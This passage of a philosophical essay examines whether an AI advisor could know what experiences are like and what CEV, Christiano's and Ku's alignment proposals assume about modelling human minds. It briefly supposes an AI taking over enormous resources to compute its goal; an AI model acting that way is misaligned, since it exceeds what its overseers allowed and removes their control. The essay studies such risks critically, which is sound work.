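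David Lewis held that Mary gains the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise red, but no information. On this view, the advisor knows everything there is to know about pain and resembles a swimming coach who cannot swim but may still be very good. However, Lewis's own account of value requires a judge of value to have accurate powers of imagination, which the advisor would lack. Harsanyi's definition mentions only factual information and careful reasoning, so it might let the advisor qualify.

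Alter argues against the view that Mary gains only abilities by describing John, who has seen red but no other colour. A brain injury leaves John unable to imagine, remember or recognise red, and he later recovers these abilities without seeing red again. He recovers them for red and not for green, so he seems to have kept some information about red throughout. Laurence Nemirow, who shares Lewis's view, replies that knowing what an experience is like is supposed to be immediate, and that whatever John kept is quite different. The case is suggestive, though a defender of the ability view could say that John kept the basis of the ability and lost only its use.

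A third group of philosophers think Mary comes to grasp an old fact in a new way. The advisor already has a concept that picks out the patient's pain, something like "the feeling this operation usually causes in people like her". Alter calls this a relational concept because it identifies a feeling by its connections to other things, whereas a pure concept captures the feeling as the quality it is. An advisor with only relational concepts could predict the pain, compare it with other pains and recommend morphine, but it could not think the patient's thought "I couldn't go through *that* again" as she thinks it. It might also give the pain too little weight, as people do with facts they know only in the abstract, which is why Railton asked for vividness as well as information.

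None of the three views requires the advisor to have been in pain. Alter discusses several ways of getting phenomenal knowledge without having the experience. One comes from Daniel Dennett's story about RoboMary, a robot whose colour vision works only in shades of grey. RoboMary looks at a tomato and records the thousands of internal settings it produces in her. She then builds a model of herself with normal colour vision, works out the settings the tomato would have produced in it, and adjusts her own to match. Now she knows what seeing red is like, although she has never seen red. Jackson later agreed that false memory traces would be enough for such knowledge.

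Alter objects that RoboMary cheats because she uses the physical facts to put herself into a state that contains the answer, rather than deducing from them what red is like. This objection protects the claim that what red is like cannot be deduced from the physical facts, but an advisor has no reason to avoid RoboMary's method. It could write into itself the traces that an operation leaves in a patient. The resulting state would not itself be an experience, just as knowing what red is like is not an experience when one is neither seeing nor imagining red.

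RoboMary, however, could see red if somebody unlocked her colour vision. Alter follows a suggestion by David Chalmers that this kind of stored knowledge depends on faint experiences in thought, dispositions to have them, and dispositions to recognise the original feeling. A system incapable of any experience would apparently have none of these. So on this account an advisor need not have suffered, but it must be a system that could suffer. Dennett would probably reject this extra condition, since he thinks knowing consists only in having the right settings.

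### Valuing an experience before having it

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) applies Mary's case to an ordinary decision. People often decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way, because they would need at least a rough value for each outcome, and the value they care about depends on what the outcome will be like for them. Having a first child is "epistemically transformative", meaning that a person cannot know what it is like until it happens, because nothing they have experienced is close enough. They therefore have no basis for assigning the value. Parenthood may also be personally transformative, replacing the core preferences the person would have used to judge it.

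Rules for choosing under ignorance do not help. A cautious person can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and an optimist can pick the option with the best possible outcome, but both must already know how good or bad the outcomes are. Paul imagines a visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite or anything like it. The visitor can list "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" among the outcomes, but does not know how intense the delight or disgust would be.

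Paul's argument concerns ordinary human beings. In a footnote she allows that Jackson's Mary, with all of science at her disposal, might be able to work out which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her. Paul sets this possibility aside because nobody facing a real decision has such knowledge. She also says that determining the values is impossible under realistic constraints but not in principle. An advisor that knew all of neuroscience would not be under those constraints, so her argument does not show that the advisor would be as badly placed to determine the values as a prospective parent is.

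Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, think that even a prospective parent can estimate the value of having a child. They distinguish what an experience is like from how valuable it is. If Mary prefers sugar to salt and her guard prefers salt to sugar, the same sensation is worth more to one of them than to the other. Someone can also know an experience's value without knowing what it feels like. People know enough to refuse torture for a couple of dollars, though hardly any of them know what torture is like.

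They describe three sources of evidence: testimony, behaviour and similar experiences. A fairground's Mystery Closet gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and every one of its thousands of customers says they greatly valued it, so Mary has good reason to go in. Nobody knows what it is like to be Sparky, a dog chasing a seagull along a beach, but his wagging tail and bright eyes show that he is enjoying himself. If Mary has hated every intensely salty, savoury food she has eaten, she will probably hate Vegemite. Lewis had observed that comparing Vegemite to Marmite doesn't help someone who has never tasted Marmite, but most people have tasted something salty.

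Suppose that 100 people similar to Susan have had an experience that is new to her. Eighty of them rate it +10 and 20 rate it −5. If Susan is as likely to react like any one of them as like any other, its expected value for her is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 8 − 1 = 7.

If the alternative is worth 3, she has good reason to go ahead, and the calculation doesn't require knowing what the experience is like.

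The advice depends on whether these 100 people are the right comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example based on work by Sarah Moss. If half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do, then a woman who might decline one cannot assume that she has a 50% chance of finding it miraculous. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 people share Susan's dread of crowds, and that five of them rated the experience +10 and the other 15 rated it −5. Based on this group, the expected value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−5) = −1.25, so the same 100 ratings support the opposite advice. An advisor with detailed knowledge of the mechanism could do much better than a survey here, because it could find out whether a dread of crowds affects how people react.

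The raters have also been through the experience, and it may have changed them. Parents, for example, rate parenthood using preferences that parenthood may have given them. If heroin addicts gave heroin +10, an advisor would have to decide whether to count their ratings. Dougherty and colleagues accept that changing preferences, along with sparse or conflicting evidence, can make a decision very hard, but they argue that these problems are familiar and have nothing special to do with ignorance of what an experience is like. That seems correct, because someone who knew exactly how heroin feels would still have to decide whether an addict's enthusiasm was a reason to take it.

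There is some evidence that first-hand acquaintance helps less than Paul assumes. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones.

### Authentic choice

Paul's main reply to the argument from testimony concerns authenticity. In one example, Anne has always believed that having a child would make her miserable, but she has one because the evidence shows that it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre because Anne ignores her own sense of what the life would be like. According to Villiger, Paul thinks a choice made without imagining the outcome would be inauthentic even if the person miraculously knew the outcome's value.

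Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre about Anne, who has learned that she was wrong about what would satisfy her. They suggest that Paul conflates two ways of deliberating in the first person, imagining having the experience oneself and aiming to satisfy one's own preferences. Authenticity may well require Anne to aim at what *she* wants, but it is hard to see why it should restrict the evidence she uses to find out what would satisfy her.

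Even if Paul is right about Anne, the requirement does not apply to an advisor. Authenticity is a standard for people deciding how to live their own lives, and a doctor can recommend a drug without imagining how it feels. But authenticity may still matter to the person receiving the advice. If Susan goes on tour because her advisor has worked out that touring is worth 7 to her, she is in Anne's position. Having an improved version of Susan as the advisor would make little difference. Paul doubts that even a perfect duplicate of someone, after having a child, could tell the original what it was like.

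This is harmless for a philosopher who uses the advisor to define Susan's good, because what is good for her is a separate question from how she should decide. It is more serious for a superintelligence that acts on its conclusions, since Susan might then make no choice at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Farbod Akhlaghi's view that we have a moral duty not to interfere when people choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become.

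Paul's own solution is that people can choose such an experience for the sake of discovery, whether it turns out well or badly. An advisor who accepted this would need to know whether Susan wants to find out what the new life is like, which is a fact about her attitudes. But as Villiger notes, wanting to discover something does not help in choosing between two transformative options, and touring and village medicine may both be transformative.

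Sometimes an authentic choice is unavailable. Parents of a deaf child usually have to decide about a cochlear implant before the child is three. Hearing parents do not know what growing up deaf is like, so they have to rely on evidence from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this evidence is unlikely to settle the matter, because someone who has grown up in a deaf community cannot easily value the hearing life they might have had, and the same holds in reverse. If an advisor collected ratings from both groups, nobody in either group could rate both lives from experience.

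### Knowing every experience from the inside

An advisor who knew what every experience is like would not need to rely on ratings. In *Omnisubjectivity*, Zagzebski argues that an omniscient God must have this knowledge, grasping perfectly and completely the first-person perspective of every conscious creature. God must know how Mary's experience changed when she left the room, as well as that it changed. Zagzebski thinks the only way to tell two feelings apart is to have them, at least in imagination.

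Zagzebski models God's knowledge of creatures' experiences on empathy. She borrows an example from Julinna Oxley, whose friend has lost a mother with whom she had a difficult relationship. To empathise, Oxley has to imagine the loss as her friend sees it, with anger and guilt mixed into the grief. Imagining the loss of her own mother, with whom she gets on well, would not be enough. Throughout, she remains aware that she is Oxley and that her grief is a copy of her friend's. Zagzebski's God empathises in this way, without error, with every sensation, mood, belief, desire and choice of every creature, and never forgets that it is not the creature.

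Such an advisor could avoid much of the trouble with comparing lives. It would not need the amnesia in Sobel's procedure, because it could have copies of Susan's peace in the convent and her later loss of faith at the same time. Zagzebski conjectures that a copy of an emotion or sensation is itself an emotion or sensation, whereas a copy of a judgement or choice is not itself a judgement or choice. The advisor could therefore feel the peace of the convent without believing in its religion. It could also appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one without becoming a chameleon, since it would keep its own perspective.

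Her conjecture does not cover desires, and the heroin case depends on them. If a copy of a craving is itself a craving, an advisor that fully understands the addict will want heroin too. If copying a craving is more like copying a judgement, the advisor can recognise how strong the craving is without wanting heroin, but it may not have really grasped what craving is like.

A related objection is that an advisor cannot perfectly copy a person's experience while aware that it is a copy. Severe pain can drive everything else from a person's mind. An advisor that remembers the pain is somebody else's has a distance from it that the patient lacks, and if it loses that distance, it can no longer advise. Zagzebski grants that empathy never produces an exact copy in this respect, but replies that the copy can include a copy of the other person's sense of being herself. The remaining difference may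 matter for a claim about divine perfection, but an advisor could probably tolerate it.

In *Omnisubjectivity, counteractuals, and relating perfectly to subjectivity*, Green (2026) raises a problem that is harder for an advisor to dismiss. Zagzebski wants God's knowledge of experience to be direct, and by her 2023 book she also thought it must cover creatures who could have existed but never will. Green argues that these requirements conflict. A mother whose husband telephones to say that her five-year-old has broken an arm on a trampoline can imagine how it felt. She can imagine just as well, and in the same way, how it would have felt if the child had landed on her head. She knows which one happened only because her husband told her. Perception would put her in direct contact with the child's actual pain, but she cannot perceive pain that never occurs. Green proposes that God has something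 like perception for actual creatures and something like introspection for merely possible ones.

Almost every life that Susan's advisor compares is merely possible. Direct access to Susan's mind would show the advisor how she feels now, but it would have to use imagination, or whatever an AI has instead, to work out how she would feel as a touring musician. Its accuracy would be limited by how well it understood the ways she would change.

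Omnisubjectivity may also be terrible for the advisor. If a copy of a pain is a pain, an advisor to all of humanity would suffer everyone's pain. In the 2023 book, which Green quotes, Zagzebski says that having a feeling in imagination is not the same as having the feeling. If so, the advisor would suffer less, but it is also less clear that imagination supplies what Mary lacked.

### An advisor with no experiences

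An AI advisor might be at the other extreme and have no experiences at all. *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, holds that experts do not know whether the most advanced systems will soon be conscious. *Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that factual knowledge, as philosophers have traditionally analysed it, does not require experience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar point about desire, although it acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. A non-conscious advisor could apparently know, then, that the patient will be in pain and that she would accept the pain in order to walk, but neither argument shows that the advisor could know what the pain is like.

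Some recent work suggests that a non-conscious advisor could not know what experiences are like. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes Mary's case to show that complete computational knowledge of an experience does not amount to having it. This is plausible, but having an experience is different from knowing what it is like, as Alter's cases show. Ruling out phenomenal knowledge in a non-conscious system also requires something like Chalmers's suggestion that such knowledge depends on a capacity for experience.

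*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) argues that language models can describe themselves as conscious simply because the concept occurs in their training data. A model's moving description of grief, for example, is therefore poor evidence that it knows what grief is like. But the training data also contain an enormous amount of testimony about grief from people who do know, and Dougherty and colleagues' method uses testimony.

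Lacking an experience might occasionally help an advisor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nomy Arpaly's example of a family who don't believe a depressed relative's reports because they overestimate how well they can imagine depression. An advisor that knew it could not imagine depression would not have that reason to discount the reports.

An advisor can't rely on testimony about experiences nobody has had, such as being one of the better-informed people whose advice full-information theories appeal to, or living the new kinds of life that a superintelligence might make possible. It could predict what people would say after having them, but it would need some reason to think that their reports reflected how they felt. Suppose a change to the brain made people rate every day +10. A conscious advisor might make the same change to itself and find out whether the days had become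 any better. A non-conscious advisor could only check how closely the altered brains resembled those of contented people, and would have to decide which resemblances mattered.

Yudkowsky left this difficulty open in 2013, writing that he did not know how his advisor could care about conscious experiences without having any. He added that he had come to find consciousness less mysterious, but that this had not helped him much with modelling "things getting wet without modeling any water".

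## What coherent extrapolated volition and its relatives assume about reading minds

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known attempt to turn the idealised advisor into a procedure that starts from information an AI could get. Later proposals define parts of CEV more precisely, mostly by assuming that the AI knows more about people's brains.

### The 2004 procedure

The procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, takes in everything the AI knows, including information about each person. That information might be a "complete readout of your brain-state" or only an approximate model of the mind. Yudkowsky does not explain how the AI would get a readout or a model for everyone alive.

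The AI then works out how each person's wishes would change if they knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is, or had longer to think. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see and prefer a method that takes only three ropes and a teddy bear. To predict this, the AI has to know how the person solves problems as well as what they want. It also extrapolates their wish to be a better person. It needs a model of how people influence one another too, because it extrapolates how they would change by growing up further together. Yudkowsky does not want it to extrapolate someone who makes every decision alone in a padded cell.

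Arbital's later version emphasises self-knowledge more. In its example, a campaigner wants to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes the motive is goodness of heart. A printout of the campaigner's emotions would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and seeing it would change the campaigner's mind. An AI would need some knowledge of the mechanisms of the campaigner's mind to produce that printout, because the campaigner's own account leaves out the bitterness.

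The dynamic must also respect people's views about their own desires. It has to establish whether Fred wants a desire to count before working out what that desire implies. An AI could not do this without knowing which of his desires Fred disowns, even if it knew everything he wanted.

Sometimes even a perfect readout of a mind would lack the necessary information. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind does not contain the plan of becoming an adult human, which is in the infant's genes and its parents' minds. If the AI extrapolated only the infant's volition, it might turn the infant into some other kind of mind. This is one of his reasons for extrapolating humanity as a whole, so that other people's wishes for infants carry weight. The infant's future then depends on what the AI reads in other minds.

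### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, though he calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them. One of them, spread, measures unpredictability. If the AI can predict only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, Fred's volition about bananas is spread out, whether because of real randomness, missing information or a calculation that is too hard.

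Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would not want the banana once he had it but would complain indignantly if he didn't get it. Arbital has a more realistic case, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could give this person whichever topping they would pick if offered all three at once, which takes behavioural knowledge. It could instead choose the topping they would enjoy most, judging by their neurotransmitters, which takes knowledge of mechanism. With enough brainpower, it could also work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. These methods might lead to different pizzas, so the AI could know everything about the person and still need a rule for choosing among the methods.

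Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the wish once it was explained. At medium distance, he would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks an uncertain extrapolation can justify preventing something more easily than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The strength and clarity of preferences also matter, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Before finishing the essay,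 he came to think that such rules might belong in the world people eventually choose to live in rather than in the procedure for asking them.

The AI computes all three measures from its own model of people, so they are only as accurate as that model. If the AI knows little about Fred, it should report a wide spread, but if its model of him is wrong, it may report a narrow one. For example, if it has mistaken his guess about box A for a preference, it will find hardly any spread or muddle.

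### How detailed the model has to be

Yudkowsky, when asked how the extrapolation would work, said he had in mind a model of each individual mind, with as much detail as the changes require. The AI would approximate what would happen if someone really inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had the person think for a year, or watched their opinions develop over fifty years, but it would not need to reproduce any of these processes. It could leave out details of a person's mind that would only add to the spread of possible outcomes, or that affect wishes on which humanity would never agree, and there might be many such details.

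The necessary detail also depends on what the AI will do with the answer. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from CEV, and would prefer to decide the rest of their future themselves. In that case very crude models of individuals might be enough. He imagines an AI that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition, although it cannot say which people. (He offers this partly in reply to the worry that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would itself be a person.)

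Simple statistics support him up to a point. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of agreeing, and one person's answer is independent of another's. The AI will often be wrong about individuals. But among 10,000 people the share who agree has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004,

or 0.4 percentage points, so it will almost certainly fall between 78% and 82%. This works only if the AI's mistakes about different people cancel out. If it has misjudged how humans in general respond to a certain argument, and the true chance is 60%, then about 60% will agree, however many people it models. An error about human nature is more dangerous here than thousands of errors about individuals.

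Yudkowsky wrote that if human judgement depended on something no computer could model, the attempt at CEV would "fail early, visibly, and harmlessly" when the AI found that it couldn't predict people's moral judgements. If there was too much spread and muddle, an early version of the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

This seems right for the judgements people make now, because the AI can compare its predictions with what they say. Nobody can check a prediction of the judgement Fred would reach after fifty years of education. Two models might predict today's Fred equally well but make completely different predictions about the educated Fred, and an AI with only one of them would have no sign that its prediction could be wrong.

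Yudkowsky also considered a safeguard called the Last Judge, who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. But he thought something about even a very good future was certain to horrify people today, much as the year 2000 would have horrified an American of 1800. The judge therefore could not treat horror as proof of a mistake, and by definition could not understand a long-distance volition. Predictions about people become harder to check where they are most needed, because people can find out what they would readily agree to without a superintelligence.

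Arbital does not present CEV as a goal for anyone's first advanced AI. Even a phrase like "know more" requires interpretation, so an AI would probably have to learn to do what people know they mean before they gave it CEV as a task. It would therefore need a good ordinary understanding of people before it started extrapolating their volition.

### The glass of bleach

In Yudkowsky's 2013 restatement, the AI predicts that the person with the glass of bleach will drink it, separates that person's values from their beliefs, and reruns the decision using those values and the AI's own beliefs. He considers the prediction straightforward in principle because prediction has a mathematical ideal, Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis and favours simpler ones.

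Suppose that the person values a drink of water at +10, a drink of bleach at −1,000 and staying thirsty at 0, and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the glass holds bleach. For them, drinking is worth

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 9.99 − 1 = 8.99,

so they drink. The AI has seen the bottle and is 99% sure that the glass holds bleach. With that belief and the same values, drinking is worth

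0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−1,000) = 0.1 − 990 = −989.9,

and the rerun decision is to leave the glass alone.

An advisor can predict that the person will drink from behavioural knowledge alone, but to find the −1,000 it must know the person's attitudes. Even unlimited evidence about behaviour might not reveal those attitudes, since someone who wanted to drink bleach would pick up the same glass.

To replace the beliefs, the AI must also match its concepts to the person's. It may describe the glass in terms of molecules, but the person's values are about "water", which can include tap water with a little chlorine in it. Other wishes are harder to match. In the 2004 essay, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone, but no such beings exist. An AI that merely corrected this belief might conclude that Fred's wish was empty. Yudkowsky supposes the AI instead predicts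 that Fred's desire to be free of hatred would survive the discovery and even grow stronger. To predict this, the AI has to know which part of the wish Fred cares about and how he would react to losing the rest.

Running the decision again assumes that the person's way of deciding still works, and is still their own, when it starts from beliefs they have never had. This is safe to assume about the glass, because people have often found out that a drink was not what they thought. It is much less safe for the hunter-gatherer whom Yudkowsky asks about the code of an AI, because nearly all the beliefs the AI would insert are foreign to him.

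### Christiano's single brain

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal precisely enough to leave no room for interpretation. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value, rather than a list of values. In the summary given in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a designer makes a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment where that brain could spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) the brain finally settles on.

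The person in the model separates their values from their beliefs by thinking, so the AI doesn't have to. The AI needs only the conclusion, and it doesn't have to run the model if it can reason about what the person would conclude. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is exactly defined although nobody could count them. Mathematicians can still estimate that number closely, but only because primes thin out in a regular way, with about one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers in the range being prime. The AI would have to find some comparable regularity in how a person's moral views develop over centuries.

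Christiano hoped that if people can see roughly what such a process would produce, an AI as capable as people can see it too, perhaps by watching or asking them. But he doubted that the AI would make the necessary inferences. Critics added that if the AI found no shortcut, it might take over enormous resources to compute the answer.

Another objection is that choices about how to model the brain contain hidden moral choices. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the modelled brain should get hungry. Hungry people are less charitable and reason less well, which suggests leaving hunger out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes people care about one another, so a brain that had never been hungry might reach less compassionate conclusions. The designer also has to decide whose brain to use, whether it can go for walks and how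 long it should think. Small differences could grow over centuries of reflection. The brain's moral philosophy might eventually settle down, but that too could depend on how the designer sets up the environment. If the AI then used all its power to pursue a slightly wrong utility function, the result could be very different from that of pursuing the right one.

This objection seems strong to me against using the proposal to define what is good, but weaker against Christiano's limited claim for it. He thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution. He also argued that under the threat of catastrophe it made sense to focus on survival and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

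He later changed the proposal, which reduced what the AI must know. The later version relies on what people would say in a future where their AI protects them while they think and each generation can delegate decisions to the next, rather than on a lone brain in an artificial environment. One of his reasons was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about the abstract 2012 definition, but would have to be good at predicting people and the real future anyway. He also worried that people in very strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions.

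A critic replied that the relevant people might live in a future the AI considered very unlikely, so it would have little practice predicting them. Christiano answered that he wanted them to be as similar as possible to the people who would really exist. He also admitted a problem for which he had no clear solution. People in a possible future may be attached to it because it is theirs. If they realise that an earlier mistake has spoiled their world, and that saying so would lead the AI to choose another world without them, they have a reason to keep quiet, so the AI could predict their answers perfectly and still not learn what they thought.

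### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI, by contrast, requires as much knowledge of the brain as anyone could have. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku supposes that the AI has no limit on computing power and starts with a full, fine-grained model of what causes what in the world, including inside every adult's brain. Ku tends to picture an oracle that has this model, but thinks whole-brain emulations would probably also suffice.

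The AI has to use the causal model to work out what each brain believes and wants. It looks for a "decision algorithm", which describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences, and for a translation from brain states into states of that algorithm. Suppose the AI lets Fred's brain run for one second and then translates the result into beliefs and preferences. The translation is acceptable only if the AI gets the same answer by translating Fred's state first and then letting the algorithm take the corresponding step.

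Many translations might pass, so Ku adds criteria for choosing the best. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a good algorithm describes the brain's workings briefly while explaining as much of them as possible. It also has coherent probabilities and chooses suitable means to its ends. Ku uses these criteria to interpret Fred, much as Lewis used his principles to interpret Karl, but Ku wrote the criteria as computer code.

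Next the AI has to find out what the beliefs and preferences are about. Ku starts with sensory states that refer only to their own occurrence and builds other contents from them using logic and causation. Fred can think about the diamond because he can think of something as the cause of certain sensations.

To extrapolate a person's values, the AI simulates every way the person could continue. It combines the resulting values, giving more weight to continuations that are more likely, that better satisfy the person's own standards for changing their mind, and that change the person's values less for unrelated reasons. A final rule combines the values of different people.

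An obvious objection is that this is unworkable. Some readers compared it to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer can run. Ku accepted the comparison and summarised the project as "AIXI for Friendliness", but said the only part Ku knew of that could not be computed was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. A finite approximation could replace it, and Ku said the rest could be computed given an astronomical amount of time. Code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one, so only about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests.

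This answers the objection that the proposal is vague. But a computable program can still return the wrong values, and nobody can run this one on a real brain and compare its output with what the person cares about.

Another critic asked how the AI would tell an improvement in someone's values from a distortion, since one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change that does not come from satisfying the person's own standards for deciding what to value. If Susan comes to love jazz because her friends do, this is a distortion if she thinks friends should not influence her taste, but not if she wants to find new enthusiasms through her friends. The answer is clear when Susan has such standards, but if she has never thought about the matter, the AI has to find a standard in her brain that she would not recognise.

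Ku thinks this attention to standards is an advantage over Christiano's proposal. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku argues that simulating a whole person includes their biases along with their moral reasoning, so the simulated person may stagnate in their moral blind spots or go subtly mad in such strange circumstances. Ku says it would be cleaner to understand the moral reasoning and extrapolate only that. But in the earlier summary, Ku had given up on extracting a person's standards and working on them directly, because the brain is too messy, and had turned to simulating many continuations of the person. So both proposals rely on what whole people would go on to think. Ku's proposal has the advantage that the AI can give bad continuations less weight, but only if it has identified the person's standards correctly.

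A different critic doubted that the AI should look for values in the brain at all. A thermostat's spring opens or closes a switch, but nobody can tell from the spring whether the thermostat is meant to warm the room or cool it. That depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. The critic suggested inferring preferences from all kinds of data about people. Ku did not object to using such data in practice, as long as the AI has an accurate concept of what it is approximating. Ku also argued that a person's reasoning about causes is enough to connect the brain with things outside it.

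The critic then imagined a being that, like Dennett's Martians, predicts a person's behaviour from physics alone, and asked for whom "Fred wants the diamond" would be the better explanation. Ku had said earlier in the exchange that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role. This does not remove the difficulty, because a being with unlimited computation gains nothing from a short description. It would use Ku's criteria only because Ku had told it to. Those criteria may well be right, but studying the brain in more detail would not show this.

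The available information can also be insufficient in a simpler way. Ku's first version recorded only the order in which a person ranks outcomes. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C might prefer B to an even chance of A or C, or might prefer the gamble, and the order alone doesn't show which. When a reader pointed this out, Ku agreed and planned to include people's rankings of gambles.

### Doing without the extrapolation

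Some proposals avoid most of these demands by extrapolating less. *Coherent aggregated volition* (Goertzel, 2010) proposes combining the volitions people actually have and looking for a consistent and compact result. The AI does not have to predict what anyone would think after fifty years. But a mistake that everyone shares, and that conflicts with nothing else they believe, could remain in the result.

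Recent critics mostly doubt that there is anything for the extrapolation to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. It discusses a story by Yudkowsky in which religious terrorists and an atheist each plan to build a superintelligence. The paper interprets the two sides as discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition, but in the story they agree only on the procedure, which the terrorists expect to favour Islam. Yudkowsky also accepts that the procedure might find nothing that humanity wants. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint, and aims at the varied goals that people and institutions have now.

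*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees with CEV that an AI should not simply copy what people now choose, but objects that CEV requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any goal depends on them. CEV already includes accuracy and competence in its idea of knowing more and thinking better, and designers can check both today. The standard would also stop an AI from deceiving people for their own good, even if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve. An AI that met this standard could tell Fred where the diamond is while knowing almost nothing about him. It could help Susan much less, because her choice between touring and medicine depends on what she values.

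Reading everyone's values perfectly would not be enough to make CEV safe, either. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a criticism by Thomas Cederborg of Bostrom's original parliament, which started negotiations from the assumption that each member has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. For everyone else, a random dictator is then worth about

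0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing. The 1% could demand the entire future in exchange for not creating hell, and the others would be slightly better off if they agreed. A more accurate reading of those people's wishes would only confirm their threat.

None of these proposals explains how the AI would get phenomenal knowledge. Christiano's might work without it, because a person who knows what pain is like can take that into account while deliberating, provided the model reproduces their judgement faithfully. Ku's causal model would include everything that leads people to describe their pain as they do, but Mary had that kind of knowledge about colour before she left her room.

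| Proposal | Behavioural knowledge | Knowledge of mechanism | Knowledge of attitudes | Phenomenal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's CEV, 2004 | Yes, including how people would respond to new facts and arguments | As much as the extrapolation needs | Yes, including which desires people want to count | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky's restatement, 2013 | Yes | Enough to rerun a decision with new beliefs | Yes, with values separated from beliefs | Left as an open problem |
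| Christiano's single brain, 2012 | Only what the modelled person would conclude | A mathematical model of one brain | Left to the modelled person | Left to the modelled person |
| Christiano's later version | What people in realistic futures would say | None beyond what prediction needs | Left to those people | Left to those people |
| Ku's MetaEthical.AI | Yes, for all possible inputs | A complete causal model of each adult brain | Worked out from the mechanism by fixed criteria | Not specified |
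| Goertzel's aggregated volition | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, but only people's actual volitions | Not specified |

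## Whether a detailed simulation of a person is needed, and whether it would be a person

An advisor may need a very detailed model of a person's mind to extrapolate their wishes. A coarse model of Susan may miss what she would want after ten years of touring as a musician. A full simulation, which reproduces the workings of her mind as well as her behaviour, might capture it, but the simulation might also be a person. She could spend ten lonely years on a simulated tour, and the advisor would switch her off once it had its answer.

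### How a prediction could become a person

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) explains the danger by comparing models of people to models of planets. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with cycles and epicycles that looked little like the solar system. Later, accurate models followed a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment. An AI trying to predict people accurately might likewise arrive at models that closely resemble people. If it asked such a model of Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, the model would answer yes for much the same reasons as he does. He thinks the model could well be a person, even if it might not be the same person as him.

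The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because a model can leave out whatever doesn't affect what it is used to predict. An astronomer calculating the orbit of Uranus includes its mass, position and velocity but not its weather, because the weather doesn't affect the orbit. Whether a model of Susan can leave out whatever makes her conscious depends on how much that affects her choices. It may have very little effect when she chooses a train, but a great deal when she decides whether to live with chronic pain.

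The number of simulations could be enormous, because an AI may try many hypotheses about each person and discard most of them. If it tried a thousand detailed simulations of each of eight billion people, it would create and delete eight trillion simulations.

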